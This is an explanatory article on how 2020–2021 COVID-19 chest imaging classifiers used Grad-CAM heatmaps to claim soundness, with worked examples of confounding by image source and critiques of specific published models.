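# Grad-CAM heatmaps as evidence that COVID-19 chest imaging models were sound

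## COVID-19 chest imaging classifiers and how Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

A COVID-19 chest imaging classifier is a neural network that assigns a chest X-ray or computed tomography (CT) scan to a class, usually COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. Researchers published hundreds of them in 2020 and 2021. These networks output only a score for each class, so many of the papers also included heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its estimated importance to the score. Most used Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), a method that computer vision researchers had developed on photographs of everyday things such as cats and dogs. Researchers often argued that colour over the lungs showed that a classifier had learned the disease. The strength of that argument depends on the images used to train the network and on how Grad-CAM calculates the colours.

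### Why researchers turned to chest images

The standard test for infection, RT-PCR (reverse transcription polymerase chain reaction), detects the virus's genetic material in a swab from the nose or throat. In early 2020 there were not enough tests. Cohen, Morrison and Dao (2020), in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, described the first public collection of COVID-19 X-rays that March, and hoped it would lead to tools for sorting patients where tests had run out. Mitra, Basu and Saha (2020), in *Deep Learning for Screening COVID-19 using Chest X-Ray Images*, also criticized RT-PCR for being slow and laborious and for missing too many infections.

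Hospitals, by contrast, already had X-ray machines, and a portable unit can be taken to the bedside. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (Cohen, Morrison and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper on the same collection from later that year, puts the radiation dose of a standard chest X-ray at about 0.02 millisieverts, compared with 7 for a chest CT. CT had better early results, however. The review *Imaging of COVID-19 pneumonia* cites a study of 1,014 patients in which CT had a sensitivity of 97%, with RT-PCR as the reference.

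Cohen and colleagues report that, between March and May 2020, five radiologists' societies advised against diagnosing COVID-19 from images alone. Infected patients can have normal images, and other conditions can cause similar abnormalities. The societies did accept imaging for triage where resources were short, so a classifier could help with triage but could hardly replace a diagnostic test.

The typical sign of COVID-19 pneumonia on an X-ray or CT scan is ground-glass opacity, a haze thin enough that the lung's blood vessels still show through it. Denser patches, called consolidation, appear where fluid and tissue fill the air spaces. In *Chest X-ray findings in a large cohort of 1117 patients*, a study from four centres in Lombardy, radiologists found ground-glass opacity on 66.1% of first X-rays, and the changes were mostly at the edges of the lungs and in the middle and lower zones.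 Mitra and colleagues describe COVID-19 pneumonia as looking similar to other viral pneumonias and tending to affect the outer and lower lung.

Early COVID-19 may not show on a chest X-ray. About a fifth of the first X-rays in the Lombardy study were negative. *On the Use of Deep Learning for Imaging-Based COVID-19 Detection* (Okolo, Katsigiannis and colleagues, 2021) reports that X-rays show little or nothing in the first three days of symptoms and clear signs after ten to twelve days. CT can also miss early disease. The systematic review *Evaluating clinical characteristics studies produced early in the Covid-19 pandemic* cites a study in which 20 of 36 patients scanned within two days of their first symptoms had a normal CT.

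These figures matter for reading the accuracy claims. A network may well pick up something that radiologists miss, but if a fifth of infected patients have an X-ray that looks clear, an accuracy of 99% on ordinary patients would need some explaining. One early study that compared a system with human readers got a more modest result. Cohen and colleagues cite it: an AUC of 0.81, about level with six independent readers. (AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive image scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

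### The usual recipe

Most teams downloaded a network already trained on ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories, and adapted it. The early layers of such a network respond to edges and textures, which are useful in almost any picture. Researchers replace the last layer with one that has an output for each diagnosis, then train the network on X-rays. This method, called transfer learning, was attractive in 2020 because it needs far fewer images than training from scratch. In the systematic review *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) found that most of the 22 X-ray diagnosis papers they examined in detail used off-the-shelf networks such as ResNet, DenseNet and VGG. Most models that worked on single CT slices also started from networks trained on ImageNet.

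These classifiers had very few COVID-19 images to learn from. *Deep-COVID* (2020) fine-tuned four networks on about 200 COVID-19 images and 5,000 others. *An Efficient Mixture of Deep and Machine Learning Models for COVID-19* (2020) reviews earlier classifiers, including one with 62 COVID-19 images and another with 142. COVID-Net, one of the best known, had 358, compared with 5,538 normal X-rays and 8,066 showing other pneumonia.

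Many of the positives came from one GitHub repository, which Joseph Paul Cohen and his co-workers first made public in mid-February 2020. It held 123 frontal X-rays by late March. By that September it held 679, from 412 people in 26 countries, and 468 of them were images of COVID-19. The team gathered the images from journal articles and from teaching sites such as Radiopaedia and that of the Italian Society of Medical and Interventional Radiology, not from a consecutive series of patients at a hospital. They used scrapers for some images and extracted others from PDF files. They acknowledged that they had no control over what happened to an image between the hospital's archive and the PDF, and they called the collection "very biased and unbalanced" as a benchmark.

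Other public collections overlapped with Cohen's. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) lists two that were Cohen's images with new annotations. *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* (2020) used 134 images from his repository and, after a check for duplicates, added 60 from 43 recent articles and 32 from Radiopaedia. Mitra and colleagues combined 180 of Cohen's images with 25 from the Italian society, 20 from Radiopaedia and 80 from a Spanish hospital, citing a Twitter post for the hospital images. Cohen's collection already included images from the Italian society and Radiopaedia, so the same patient could have been included twice. Mitra and colleagues don't describe checking for this.

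Researchers took their negative images from older and much larger datasets. One was ChestX-ray14, the enlarged edition of a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) database first presented in *ChestX-ray8* (2017). *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) gives its size as 112,120 frontal X-rays of 30,805 patients, with labels that a language-processing program extracted from radiologists' written reports. The other was Kermany's *Pediatric Chest X-ray Pneumonia (Bacterial vs Viral vs Normal) Dataset*, which circulated on the data-science site Kaggle. It holds 5,863 images from one hospital, the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center, and all its patients were between one and five years old, whereas the mean age in Cohen's collection was 55.

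Narin, Kaya and Pamuk (2020), in *Automatic Detection of Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Using X-ray Images*, followed the recipe almost exactly. They took 341 COVID-19 images from Cohen's repository and trained five ImageNet networks on three two-class classification problems. The table gives the accuracy of their best network, ResNet50. Its last column, calculated from the image counts, gives the accuracy of a program that ignores the image and always names the larger class.

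| COVID-19 against | Negatives and their source | Accuracy | Always naming the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2,800, NIH | 96.1% | 89.1% |
| Viral pneumonia | 1,493, Kermany's children | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 2,772, Kermany's children | 99.7% | 89.0% |

COVID-19 pneumonia resembles other viral pneumonia far more than it resembles a healthy lung, so the second problem should be harder than the first, but the network made fewer mistakes on it. One would expect this result if the network was partly distinguishing adults from toddlers, though it isn't proof by itself, since the three problems also differ in size and balance.

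### Confounding by source

When the positive and negative images come from different collections, any difference between the collections predicts the label. This is called confounding by source. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease is called a shortcut. Age is the most obvious candidate, but collections also differ in their scanners, image compression, contrast, printed markers and the position of the patient. Of the 679 frontal X-rays in Cohen's collection, 161 show a patient lying down. Cohen and colleagues generally left these out of their experiments because they contain artifacts that could confound the result.

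Suppose a team trains a network on 100 COVID-19 X-rays of adults and 100 normal X-rays of small children. A haze is visible in the lower lungs in 80 of the COVID-19 X-rays and 5 of the normal ones. A network that relies on the haze gets 80 + 95 = 175 of the 200 images right, or 87.5%. A network that relies on the size and shape of the ribcage, which reflect age rather than disease, gets all 200 right. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors on these images, so the network tends to rely on the ribcage.

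Holding some images back for testing does not expose the problem. If the team sets aside 20 adults and 20 children, the ribcage rule still scores 100%. Five-fold cross-validation (training five times, with a different fifth held out each time) repeats the same test on the same mixture. Both are internal tests, whereas an external test uses images from hospitals or collections that supplied no training data. Suppose a new hospital runs the classifier on 100 infected and 100 uninfected adults. The ribcage rule labels all 200 as COVID-19, so its accuracy is 50%. The haze rule's accuracy stays at 87.5% if haze is as common there as in the original images.

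The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) hosts a description of *Batch x-ray*, a dataset built with this fault on purpose. All its pneumonia images come from the children in Kermany's collection and all its normal images come from adults in another, so that researchers can measure how much such a mixture worsens a model's performance on other data. Early COVID-19 teams often unintentionally built similar datasets, and Roberts and colleagues count child controls among the recurring sources of bias.

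Some teams recognised this problem. Okolo and colleagues, whose database combined Cohen's images, the Italian society's, ChestX-ray8 and Kermany's images of children, warned that networks can learn the dataset better than the disease, so they added a test on an independent set. Cohen and colleagues proposed testing models on images from a continent not represented in the training data. Another remedy is to draw both classes from one collection. *Toward Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Disease Classification* (2026) does this with 478 COVID-19 and 190 other pneumonia images, all from Cohen's. This removes only the crudest version of the problem, because Cohen's collection itself combines images from journals, websites and hospitals, and a website that specialised in COVID-19 cases leaves its own traces.

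Later experiments showed that networks can identify an image's source from the image itself. Accuracy on an internal test therefore does not show whether a network is detecting the disease or the source, which is why a picture of what the network uses looked valuable.

### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each made of small filters. Every filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. Late layers respond to complicated patterns but still keep a rough record of position. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between recognizing complicated patterns and locating them. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), worked only for networks with a particular final structure. Grad-CAM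 works on almost any convolutional network without retraining and needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so a team with a finished classifier could add heatmaps to its paper with very little extra computation.

The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Choose a class $c$, say COVID-19, and take its score $y^c$ before the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities.
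3. Compute the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every number in every feature map, that is, how much the score would change if that number rose slightly. Average the gradients over each map to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results, and set negative values to zero (the ReLU function):

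$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

5. Stretch the small grid to the size of the image, rescale the values, and lay them over the image as colours, usually from blue for low to red for high.

Here $k$ indexes the feature maps, $i$ and $j$ give a cell's position in the grid, and $Z$ is the number of cells. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want only the features that raise the class's score. They reason that negative cells probably belong to some other category in the picture.

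Take a network with only two feature maps of four cells each:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the gradients of the COVID-19 score are 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 over the cells of the first map. Their average is 0.5. Over the second map they are −0.5, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.1, with an average of −0.2. The weighted sum is then

$$0.5\,A^1-0.2\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.6&1\\-0.2&2\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\;\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

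The lower right quarter of the image comes out red, the upper right an intermediate colour, and the left side blue. The left side counted against COVID-19 in the calculation, but the fourth step erased that negative evidence, so a reader of the printed heatmap would think the left side was irrelevant.

### What the colours leave out

The map is coarse because many common networks reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a final grid of 7 by 7. Each cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and the smooth contours of a printed heatmap come from interpolating between 49 numbers. One cell can cover a piece of lung together with a rib, part of the heart's edge or a cable. Its value also depends on pixels outside its square, because each late filter takes in a wide stretch of the image. Earlier layers have finer grids, but the longer version of *Grad-CAM* reports that the maps get steadily worse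 there, since those layers respond to small local patterns with less meaning.

The colours also have no fixed scale. Software usually divides each map by its own highest value, so some area looks hot whenever any value is positive. In the worked example, weights a hundred times smaller would give a raw map of 0.01 and 0.02 instead of 1 and 2, but the printed picture would be identical. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and each animal a probability below one in a quadrillion. Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the right animals. The team fairly offered this as evidence of robustness, but it also shows that a vivid red patch doesn't measure the probability the network assigns to a class.

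The most important limit for the COVID-19 papers is that a heatmap shows which region influenced the classification but not which feature in that region. Selvaraju and colleagues concede this for their own example, in which the map highlights the cat but is too coarse to show why the network classifies it as a tiger cat. A hot cell over the lower lung of a COVID-19 patient may reflect ground-glass opacity. It may equally reflect something else inside the outline of the lungs, such as the spacing of an adult's ribs, the grain that a PDF's compression leaves in soft tissue, or the contrast setting of one hospital's scanner.

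Grad-CAM heatmaps are only partly accurate even in showing which parts of an image affect the network's output. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared those changes with the heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254, higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 of the rival methods but far below the 1 of perfect agreement.

The lungs also sit in the middle of a frontal chest X-ray and fill much of the frame, so even a poorly placed hot area has a good chance of touching them. Qiu measured this effect for other chest diseases in ChestX-ray14 by drawing a box around the hot area of each map, then moving the box, at the same size, to a shifted position, a random one, or the centre of the image. CAM and Grad-CAM beat the moved boxes on only two to four of seven findings, and for an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position hit the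 target every time under a loose criterion. The study is a single-author preprint and does not cover COVID-19, but the lungs are a larger target than most of the findings it tested.

### From heat on the lungs to a sound model

Grad-CAM helped catch a shortcut in a case its inventors describe. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search engine. It did well on held-out pictures from the same search, but its accuracy dropped to 82% on a different test set. The heatmaps were informative because they highlighted faces and hair, which should not have mattered to the classification. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network had picked up the difference. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%.

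COVID-19 papers mostly used Grad-CAM for the opposite purpose, to reassure readers that a model was sound. Mitra and colleagues looked at heatmaps for sample patients, wrote that the network had focused on ground-glass opacity, and reported that experts had confirmed a strong match with clinical findings. Their COVID-19 images came from the four public sources listed above, while their normal and pneumonia images all came from the NIH. Inferring from heat on the lungs that the model detects the disease is valid only if a classifier that had instead learned to identify the source of its images would be unlikely to produce heat there.

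## What papers of 2020 and 2021 concluded from their heatmaps

Some researchers who published heatmaps in 2020 and 2021 concluded that the classifier relied on a medically plausible part of the image, some that it ignored artefacts and the source of the image, and some that doctors could use the heatmap to find disease or understand a result. Readers can judge the highlighted area by looking at the picture, but to show that a classifier ignores something, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. To show that a heatmap helps doctors, they have to test it with doctors. The papers discussed here mostly supported all three claims with a figure showing a handful of coloured images.

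### How common heatmaps were

Panday, Kabir and Chowdhury (2021), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques for Detecting and Diagnosing COVID-19*, reviewed 98 papers on chest X-rays and CT scans and listed at least one visual explanation method for 33 of them. Grad-CAM was the most common, used in 17 X-ray papers and 5 CT papers. Ten papers used the older CAM, a few used other methods, and some used more than one. These counts are approximate because the survey's tables contain mistakes. One table lists Grad-CAM for COVID-Net, which used a different method, and the network DarkCovidNet appears under Grad-CAM in one table and under CAM in another.

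Only 5 of the 33 papers with a visual explanation are among the 11 that Panday and colleagues name as having checked their results with radiologists. The radiologists in those five didn't necessarily judge the heatmaps. In the X-ray studies, they helped build the datasets and commented on how suitable the systems were. Panday and colleagues list the screening paper by Mitra and colleagues under visual interpretation but not under radiologist checks, although its abstract reports validation by experts.

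The heatmaps usually accompanied very high scores, and a heatmap over the lungs made such a score easier to believe. According to *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning*, early X-ray papers commonly reported results above 95% on various measures, while COVID-19 images made up less than 5% of most of their datasets.

### Four heatmaps and a claim about image source

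In August 2021, Okolo and colleagues drew one of the strongest conclusions. They compared eleven networks, each in several versions, on 2,905 X-rays: 219 of COVID-19, 1,341 normal and 1,345 of viral pneumonia. The best version, built on EfficientNetB4, was 98.04% accurate in five-fold cross-validation and recognised 215 of the 219 COVID-19 images.

The team then presented Grad-CAM heatmaps of this network for four COVID-19 images, in which the heat was over the lungs. They concluded from this that they could be confident the network relied on regions with information about the disease, and not on information related "to artefacts in the images or to the source of the images".

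This argument has two steps, and both are weak. The first generalises from four images to the network's overall behaviour. All four images showed COVID-19, yet the conclusion also covers viral pneumonia and healthy lungs, for which the team printed no heatmaps. The team doesn't name a radiologist who read the four heatmaps or say how it chose them. Even a random choice would have proved little. If a third of the network's heatmaps had their heat outside the lungs, four picked at random would still all look right about one time in five, since $(2/3)^4 \approx 0.20$. If the team picked clear examples, as people often do for a figure, the evidence is weaker still.

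The second step infers that a network relying on the lungs is detecting the disease. This assumes that an image's source shows only outside the lungs, in letters, borders and cables. But the database included Kermany's X-rays of small children, and age and image quality are visible inside the lungs too. A network that had learned to tell the collections apart could therefore produce these same four pictures.

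Okolo and colleagues chose a collection from Hannover Medical School in Germany for their independent test because it didn't overlap with their training images. The network labelled 234 of its 243 images as COVID-19 (96.30%), 7 as normal and 2 as viral pneumonia.

However, all 243 images came from COVID-19 cases, so a program that answers "COVID-19" to every image would have got 243 out of 243. The test measures sensitivity, the share of infected patients that a classifier finds, but not how many uninfected patients it would wrongly label. If a hospital used the network on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 were infected, it would find about 96 of them at 96.30% sensitivity. It would also raise 18 false alarms if it correctly cleared 98% of the uninfected patients, or 450 if it cleared only half, and the Hannover result is equally consistent with both rates.

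The test does rule out some shortcuts. If the network had relied only on a mark that one website adds to its COVID-19 images, it would have failed on the Hannover images, which don't carry that mark. But a network that recognised the negative collections and called everything else COVID-19 would also have scored well, because images of adults from Hannover don't look like those of toddlers from Guangzhou or, perhaps, the older NIH images. Including uninfected patients from the same hospital would have helped to show whether the network was doing this or detecting COVID-19.

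The 96.30% is also high for a disease in which about a fifth of first X-rays can look clear, as in the Lombardy study. This isn't decisive, because the Hannover patients may have been sicker or further into their illness.

### Heat in a plausible place

Mitra and colleagues had made the more specific claim in April 2020 that their network focused on ground-glass opacity. Their best network was 90.13% accurate on 1,277 images in four classes: COVID-19, pneumonia, other diseases and normal. They wrote that it highlighted typical inflammation in the pneumonia images. They say experts validated the heatmaps, but they don't name the experts or explain how many there were, what they compared or whether they knew each patient's diagnosis. Since Grad-CAM marks a region and not the feature inside it, an expert who saw red over a hazy area would find a match whether the network had responded to the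 haze or to something else there.

The network's errors in the same paper give some reason for doubt. It recognised 99% of COVID-19 images in most rounds of cross-validation and mainly confused the pneumonia and other-disease classes. Images in those two classes came from the same source, and the COVID-19 images came from elsewhere. A network that classified images by their source would show this pattern. Mitra and colleagues explain the confusion differently, noting correctly that pneumonia often occurs together with the other diseases.

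*EpistoNet* (Mousavi Mojab, Shams and colleagues, 2021) used much better data. The researchers avoided the public collections, partly because they couldn't verify them, and used 1,250 COVID-19 X-rays and 1,250 others from one health system, Henry Ford in Michigan. Radiologists had reviewed and labelled each image. The model combined ten networks in two groups. On 500 held-out images, one group recognised 95% of the COVID-19 cases and the other recognised 93% of the other X-rays. Each group on its own had an overall accuracy of 92%.

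High accuracy was harder to reach when both classes came from one health system. The best standard network in the study, VGG16, reached 86% accuracy before the team improved on it. In Okolo and colleagues' mixed database, a version of VGG16 had an F1-score above 95% (the F1-score combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct). The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in their classes and training methods, but confounding by source would produce a gap in this direction.

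Mousavi Mojab and colleagues used Grad-CAM on some of their test images and found it "obvious" that the model was focusing on lung opacities. Their claim is easier to accept than the same claim about a mixed dataset, mostly because they had removed the largest source of shortcuts before making any heatmaps. The heatmaps are no better than those in other papers, and the team doesn't explain how it chose them.

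Heatmaps of normal X-rays can't be checked against an abnormality, because a healthy lung has none. Mitra and colleagues saw no highlighted regions in normal cases. Bermudez Castro, Ruiz and colleagues (2020), in *A Free Web Service for Fast COVID-19 Classification of Chest X-Ray Images*, found the heat for their "No Finding" class in the middle of the chest, between the lungs. Wang, Som and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable COVID-19 Chest X-Ray Classification via Orthogonality Constraint*, reported heat on both lungs. None of the three teams treated its result as a problem. If no heat, heat between the lungs and heat on both lungs are all acceptable for a healthy patient, it's hard to think of a heatmap of a normal X-ray that would have counted against a classifier.

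The table gives the data and heatmaps of these five papers. None gives a rule for selecting the images shown, and only Mitra and colleagues mention outside readers.

| Paper | COVID-19 images | Other images | Main result | Heatmaps shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and colleagues | 305 | 972 | 90.13% accuracy | Sample patients from four classes |
| Bermudez Castro and colleagues | 394 | 19,199 | 84.4% sensitivity and 98.0% specificity for COVID-19 | Nine, plus three errors |
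| Wang, Som and colleagues | 125 | 1,000 | 83.29% accuracy with three classes | Six test images, for four versions of the model |
| Okolo and colleagues | 219 | 2,686 | 98.04% accuracy | Four, all COVID-19 |
| Mousavi Mojab and colleagues | 1,250 | 1,250 | 95% of COVID-19 and 93% of other images correct | Some test images, right and wrong |

### Claims that the network ignored artefacts

Bermudez Castro and colleagues, at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, noticed that letters, arrows and captions differed between their datasets and could reveal the diagnosis. To make the network less likely to rely on them, they altered the training images at random, for example by cropping them, changing their brightness and covering parts of the top, where such marks often appear. They also kept each COVID-19 patient's images in a single part of the data, so that none of these patients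 appeared in both the training and test sets.

The team then printed nine CAM heatmaps, three for each class. They observed that the strongest heat lay around the lungs and that the network ignored letters and arrows. They took this to show that the network didn't base its decisions on the "noise characteristics of each dataset". In their conclusion, they also credited the altered training images with reducing overfitting, the tendency of a network to learn peculiarities of its training data. But they printed no heatmaps from a network trained without those alterations for comparison.

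A network could have scored well on their dataset by recognising only where each image came from. The two COVID-19 collections held 480 usable images, of which 394 were positive. The other two collections, one of them Kermany's images of children, supplied 19,113 images, none of them showing COVID-19. A program that labelled every image from the COVID-19 collections as positive and all others as negative would have found every positive case and correctly classified 99.6% of the negatives, because only 86 negatives came from the COVID-19 collections.

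The classifier did less well than this. Its average sensitivity for COVID-19 was 84.4% and its specificity (the share of negatives it correctly identified) was 98.0%. The paper's sensitivity figures are inconsistent. The summed results of the 50 runs give 88.4%, and the conclusion gives more than 89%. At any of these figures, the classifier wasn't a perfect detector of the source. The altered training images may well have helped, but it could still have relied partly on the source.

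Over the 50 runs, the classifier assessed COVID-19 images 3,068 times and never put one in the "No Finding" class, even though patients with COVID-19 often have X-rays that look clear. The collections may have contained few such images, since journals and teaching sites prefer striking cases, or the network may have recognised the clear ones by something other than disease, and nine heatmaps aren't enough to determine which.

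The strongest example of an audit in these papers is in *COVID-Net*, which used a method called GSInquire instead of Grad-CAM. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020), at the University of Waterloo in Canada, designed their network with a technique in which one program generates networks and a second, the inquisitor, probes them to find improvements. GSInquire uses the inquisitor to pick out the parts of an image that matter most to a prediction. It marks those parts as definite areas, whereas Grad-CAM grades the whole image from blue to red.

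Wang, Lin and Wong said they did this to audit COVID-Net and validate that it based its decisions on relevant information. The audit mattered because the network could have learned to tell image collections apart instead of recognising disease, since all the normal X-rays came from an RSNA collection and the COVID-19 images came from four others. Mousavi Mojab and colleagues report that COVID-Net was 93.3% accurate overall and 91% accurate on COVID-19 cases. The COVID-Net group later made a similar claim for *COVID-Net CXR-2*, which it audited to ensure that the network used clinical signs and not artefacts or embedded metadata. In the same paper, the group ranked GSInquire above Expected Gradients, a method that works pixel by pixel, and Grad-CAM below both.

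In *COVIDNet-CT*, Gunraj, Wang and Wong (2020) trained a network on CT slices from hospitals across China. The full dataset had 104,009 slices from 1,489 patients. In early experiments, they used GSInquire and found that the network was basing predictions on the scanner's patient table and imaging artefacts. They then added a training step that removes everything outside the patient's body. They had also excluded scans whose background had already been removed, because the contrast in those images could bias the model. The final network classified 99.1% of slices correctly and detected 97.3% of those with COVID-19.

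The team used the explanation method well: they looked for a fault, found one and changed the training. This worked because a table is easy to recognise and plainly has nothing to do with pneumonia. Any shortcut that remained after the table and background were removed had to lie inside the body, where it would be much harder to spot. The early result therefore shows that GSInquire can reveal an obvious shortcut, but it gives much less support to the team's broader claim that explanations can "ensure" that the network relies on relevant information.

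Their data also reduced the risk, because the infected, pneumonia and normal scans all came from the same national collection. But that collection drew on several hospitals, which may have contributed different proportions of each class.

### Heatmaps as help for doctors

Several teams wanted doctors to use the maps. Bermudez Castro and colleagues put theirs on a public website where anyone could upload an X-ray. One network rejected images that weren't upright frontal chest X-rays, with 99.3% accuracy, and a second classified the rest. Users received the result and a heatmap of the regions that had mattered most to it. Mousavi Mojab and colleagues wrote that radiologists and pathologists could use Grad-CAM to locate signs of COVID-19. *The Performance of Deep Neural Networks in Differentiating Chest X-Rays* reports an accuracy of 94.28% on 5,854 images and presents its own visualization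 to highlight signs of the disease and its progression.

These proposals depend on the heatmap marking the disease accurately. A doctor who uses a heatmap to locate an opacity needs to know how often the heat covers opacities and how often it covers healthy tissue. Researchers could have asked radiologists to outline the abnormal areas and calculated how much the heat overlapped them. They could also have tested whether doctors made better decisions with the maps than without them. Neither Bermudez Castro and colleagues nor Mousavi Mojab and colleagues report either test. The Brazilian team's website was already open to the public, but the team left assessing its system in hospitals and getting feedback from specialists to future work.

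A heatmap might also persuade a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis. The Brazilian paper includes three misclassified images with their heatmaps. In one, the network mistook another lung opacity for COVID-19, and the team noted that such cases look alike, especially in advanced pneumonia. When a heatmap highlights a real opacity, the doctor cannot tell from it that the diagnosis is wrong.

Wang, Som and colleagues hoped that better heatmaps would make deep learning more accepted in clinics. That would do harm if the classifiers were unsound, and their own paper shows how a team could improve its heatmaps without finding out whether its classifier was sound.

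### When the heat fell outside the lungs

Wang, Som and colleagues started from DarkCovidNet, a well-known network that Ozturk and colleagues presented in 2020. Its dataset had 125 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection and 500 normal and 500 pneumonia images from ChestX-ray8, so image source alone was enough to distinguish COVID-19 from the other two classes. Ozturk's team reported an accuracy of 98.08% for COVID-19 against normal and 87.02% for all three classes. Panday and colleagues say DarkCovidNet's heatmaps can help radiologists find the affected area.

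Wang, Som and colleagues retrained DarkCovidNet on the same data and found that its Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted scattered areas outside the lungs, on the chest bone, shoulders and diaphragm. They noted that Ozturk's team had found similar results. They considered the highlighted areas generally irrelevant to diagnosis, and saw the scatter as a weakness in the model's interpretability that better training could fix.

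Their remedy was an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. They cut the output of a late layer into $k$ blocks of equal length and arranged these as the columns of a matrix $Z$. The loss then became

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + (1-\lambda)\,\lVert Z^{\top}Z - I\rVert_F^2$$

The first part is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. The second part is zero when every column has length one and is at right angles to the others, so it pushes the blocks to carry different information. The identity matrix $I$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weight $\lambda$, which the team set at 0.8, balances the two parts, neither of which refers to lungs or disease.

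With this term, the heat in six test images moved into the lungs. Three-class accuracy rose from 78.49% to 82.03%, and to 83.29% when the team also randomly altered the training images. Accuracy in distinguishing COVID-19 from normal images rose from 97.28% to 99.04%. The team presented the new heatmaps as more exact and more useful to radiologists.

The original network separated COVID-19 from normal X-rays with an accuracy of 97.28%, yet its heatmaps were hot on shoulders and bone, at least in the three-class version that the team visualized. If those heatmaps were roughly right, the images must contain a strong shortcut that lets a network score very well using areas unrelated to COVID-19. The new network trained on the same images and could have used the same shortcut. If the heatmaps were wrong, the new network's heat on the lungs is no better evidence than the old network's heat on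 the shoulders. In either case, moving the heat to the lungs doesn't show that the network had begun to use signs of the disease.

The team could have tested this by covering the shoulders and measuring whether the original network's accuracy fell. Instead, they treated the heat as a matter of presentation and compared the two sets of pictures by eye.

Other researchers also explained unfavorable heatmaps without questioning whether the classifier was sound. Panday and colleagues noted that heat often spread over irrelevant areas, particularly the shoulders and the mediastinum, the space between the lungs that contains the heart. They listed this as a limitation of visualization techniques such as CAM and Grad-CAM. Mousavi Mojab and colleagues printed heatmaps of images that their model had misclassified as non-COVID-19. They blamed the errors on lung textures that were hard to tell apart,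 or on medical devices and wires in the image.

Devices may explain the model's errors, but they could also explain some of its correct classifications. Very ill patients tend to have more tubes and monitoring wires, so these objects could carry information about the diagnosis even within a single health system. The team could have checked whether devices were more common in one class, or whether accuracy differed between patients with and without them, but reports neither check.

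These papers treated heat over the lungs as evidence in favour of the classifier, but usually attributed heat elsewhere to problems with the visualization method, the training loss or the individual image. The exception was Gunraj and colleagues, who took the heat on the scanner table as evidence about what their network had learned and changed its training.

### Caveats and an unfavourable test

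Most of these teams were cautious about clinical use. Okolo and colleagues wrote that their models needed a larger study, with images from several devices and disease stages, before they could be used in practice. Wang, Lin and Wong called COVID-Net "by no means a production-ready solution", and the preprint of *COVIDNet-CT* called that model not yet suitable for clinical use. Bermudez Castro and colleagues added a disclaimer that only healthcare professionals should make a diagnosis. Mitra and colleagues called their results initial and wanted them repeated on larger and more varied datasets.

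These caveats concern the amount of data and the readiness of the product, not the reasoning from the heatmaps. Okolo and colleagues asked for more patients before clinical use, but in the same discussion they were confident, based on four images, that the source of the images played no part.

Wang, Som and colleagues tested their heatmaps and reported an unfavourable result. They mirrored the test images left to right and made the heatmaps again. If a network relies on an opacity in one lung, the heat should move to the other side of the picture with it, but it barely moved. For COVID-19 images, the improved network concentrated on the right side both before and after mirroring.

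COVID-19 often affects both lungs, so some heat could reasonably remain on the same side. A steady tendency toward one side of the frame, whichever lung is there, is harder to explain by disease. The team concluded that the model still lacked robustness to transformed images and left the problem to future research. The test covered only a few images, but it needed no new data or radiologists, and any of the other teams could have run it on the heatmaps they had already printed.

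## What systematic reviews found about the published models

Independent reviewers judged these papers far more harshly than the teams that produced them did. Roberts and colleagues, a collaboration led from Cambridge, reviewed papers from the first nine months of 2020 and found no model of potential clinical use. They assessed data, study design and reporting, but did not test the heatmaps. A third of the papers in Panday and colleagues' survey had some visual explanation, so many of the papers with serious faults probably had one too. Most of the faults began with the choice of images, and this overlap is no reason to think heatmaps caused them.

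### From 2,212 studies to 62

Roberts and colleagues searched journals and preprint servers for machine learning models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 studies, or 2,150 without duplicates. Two reviewers read each title and abstract, and 415 looked relevant. About 320 were still eligible after the reviewers read the full texts. A quality screen then removed four fifths of these, which left 62 papers for detailed review (61 in the review's January 2021 preprint).

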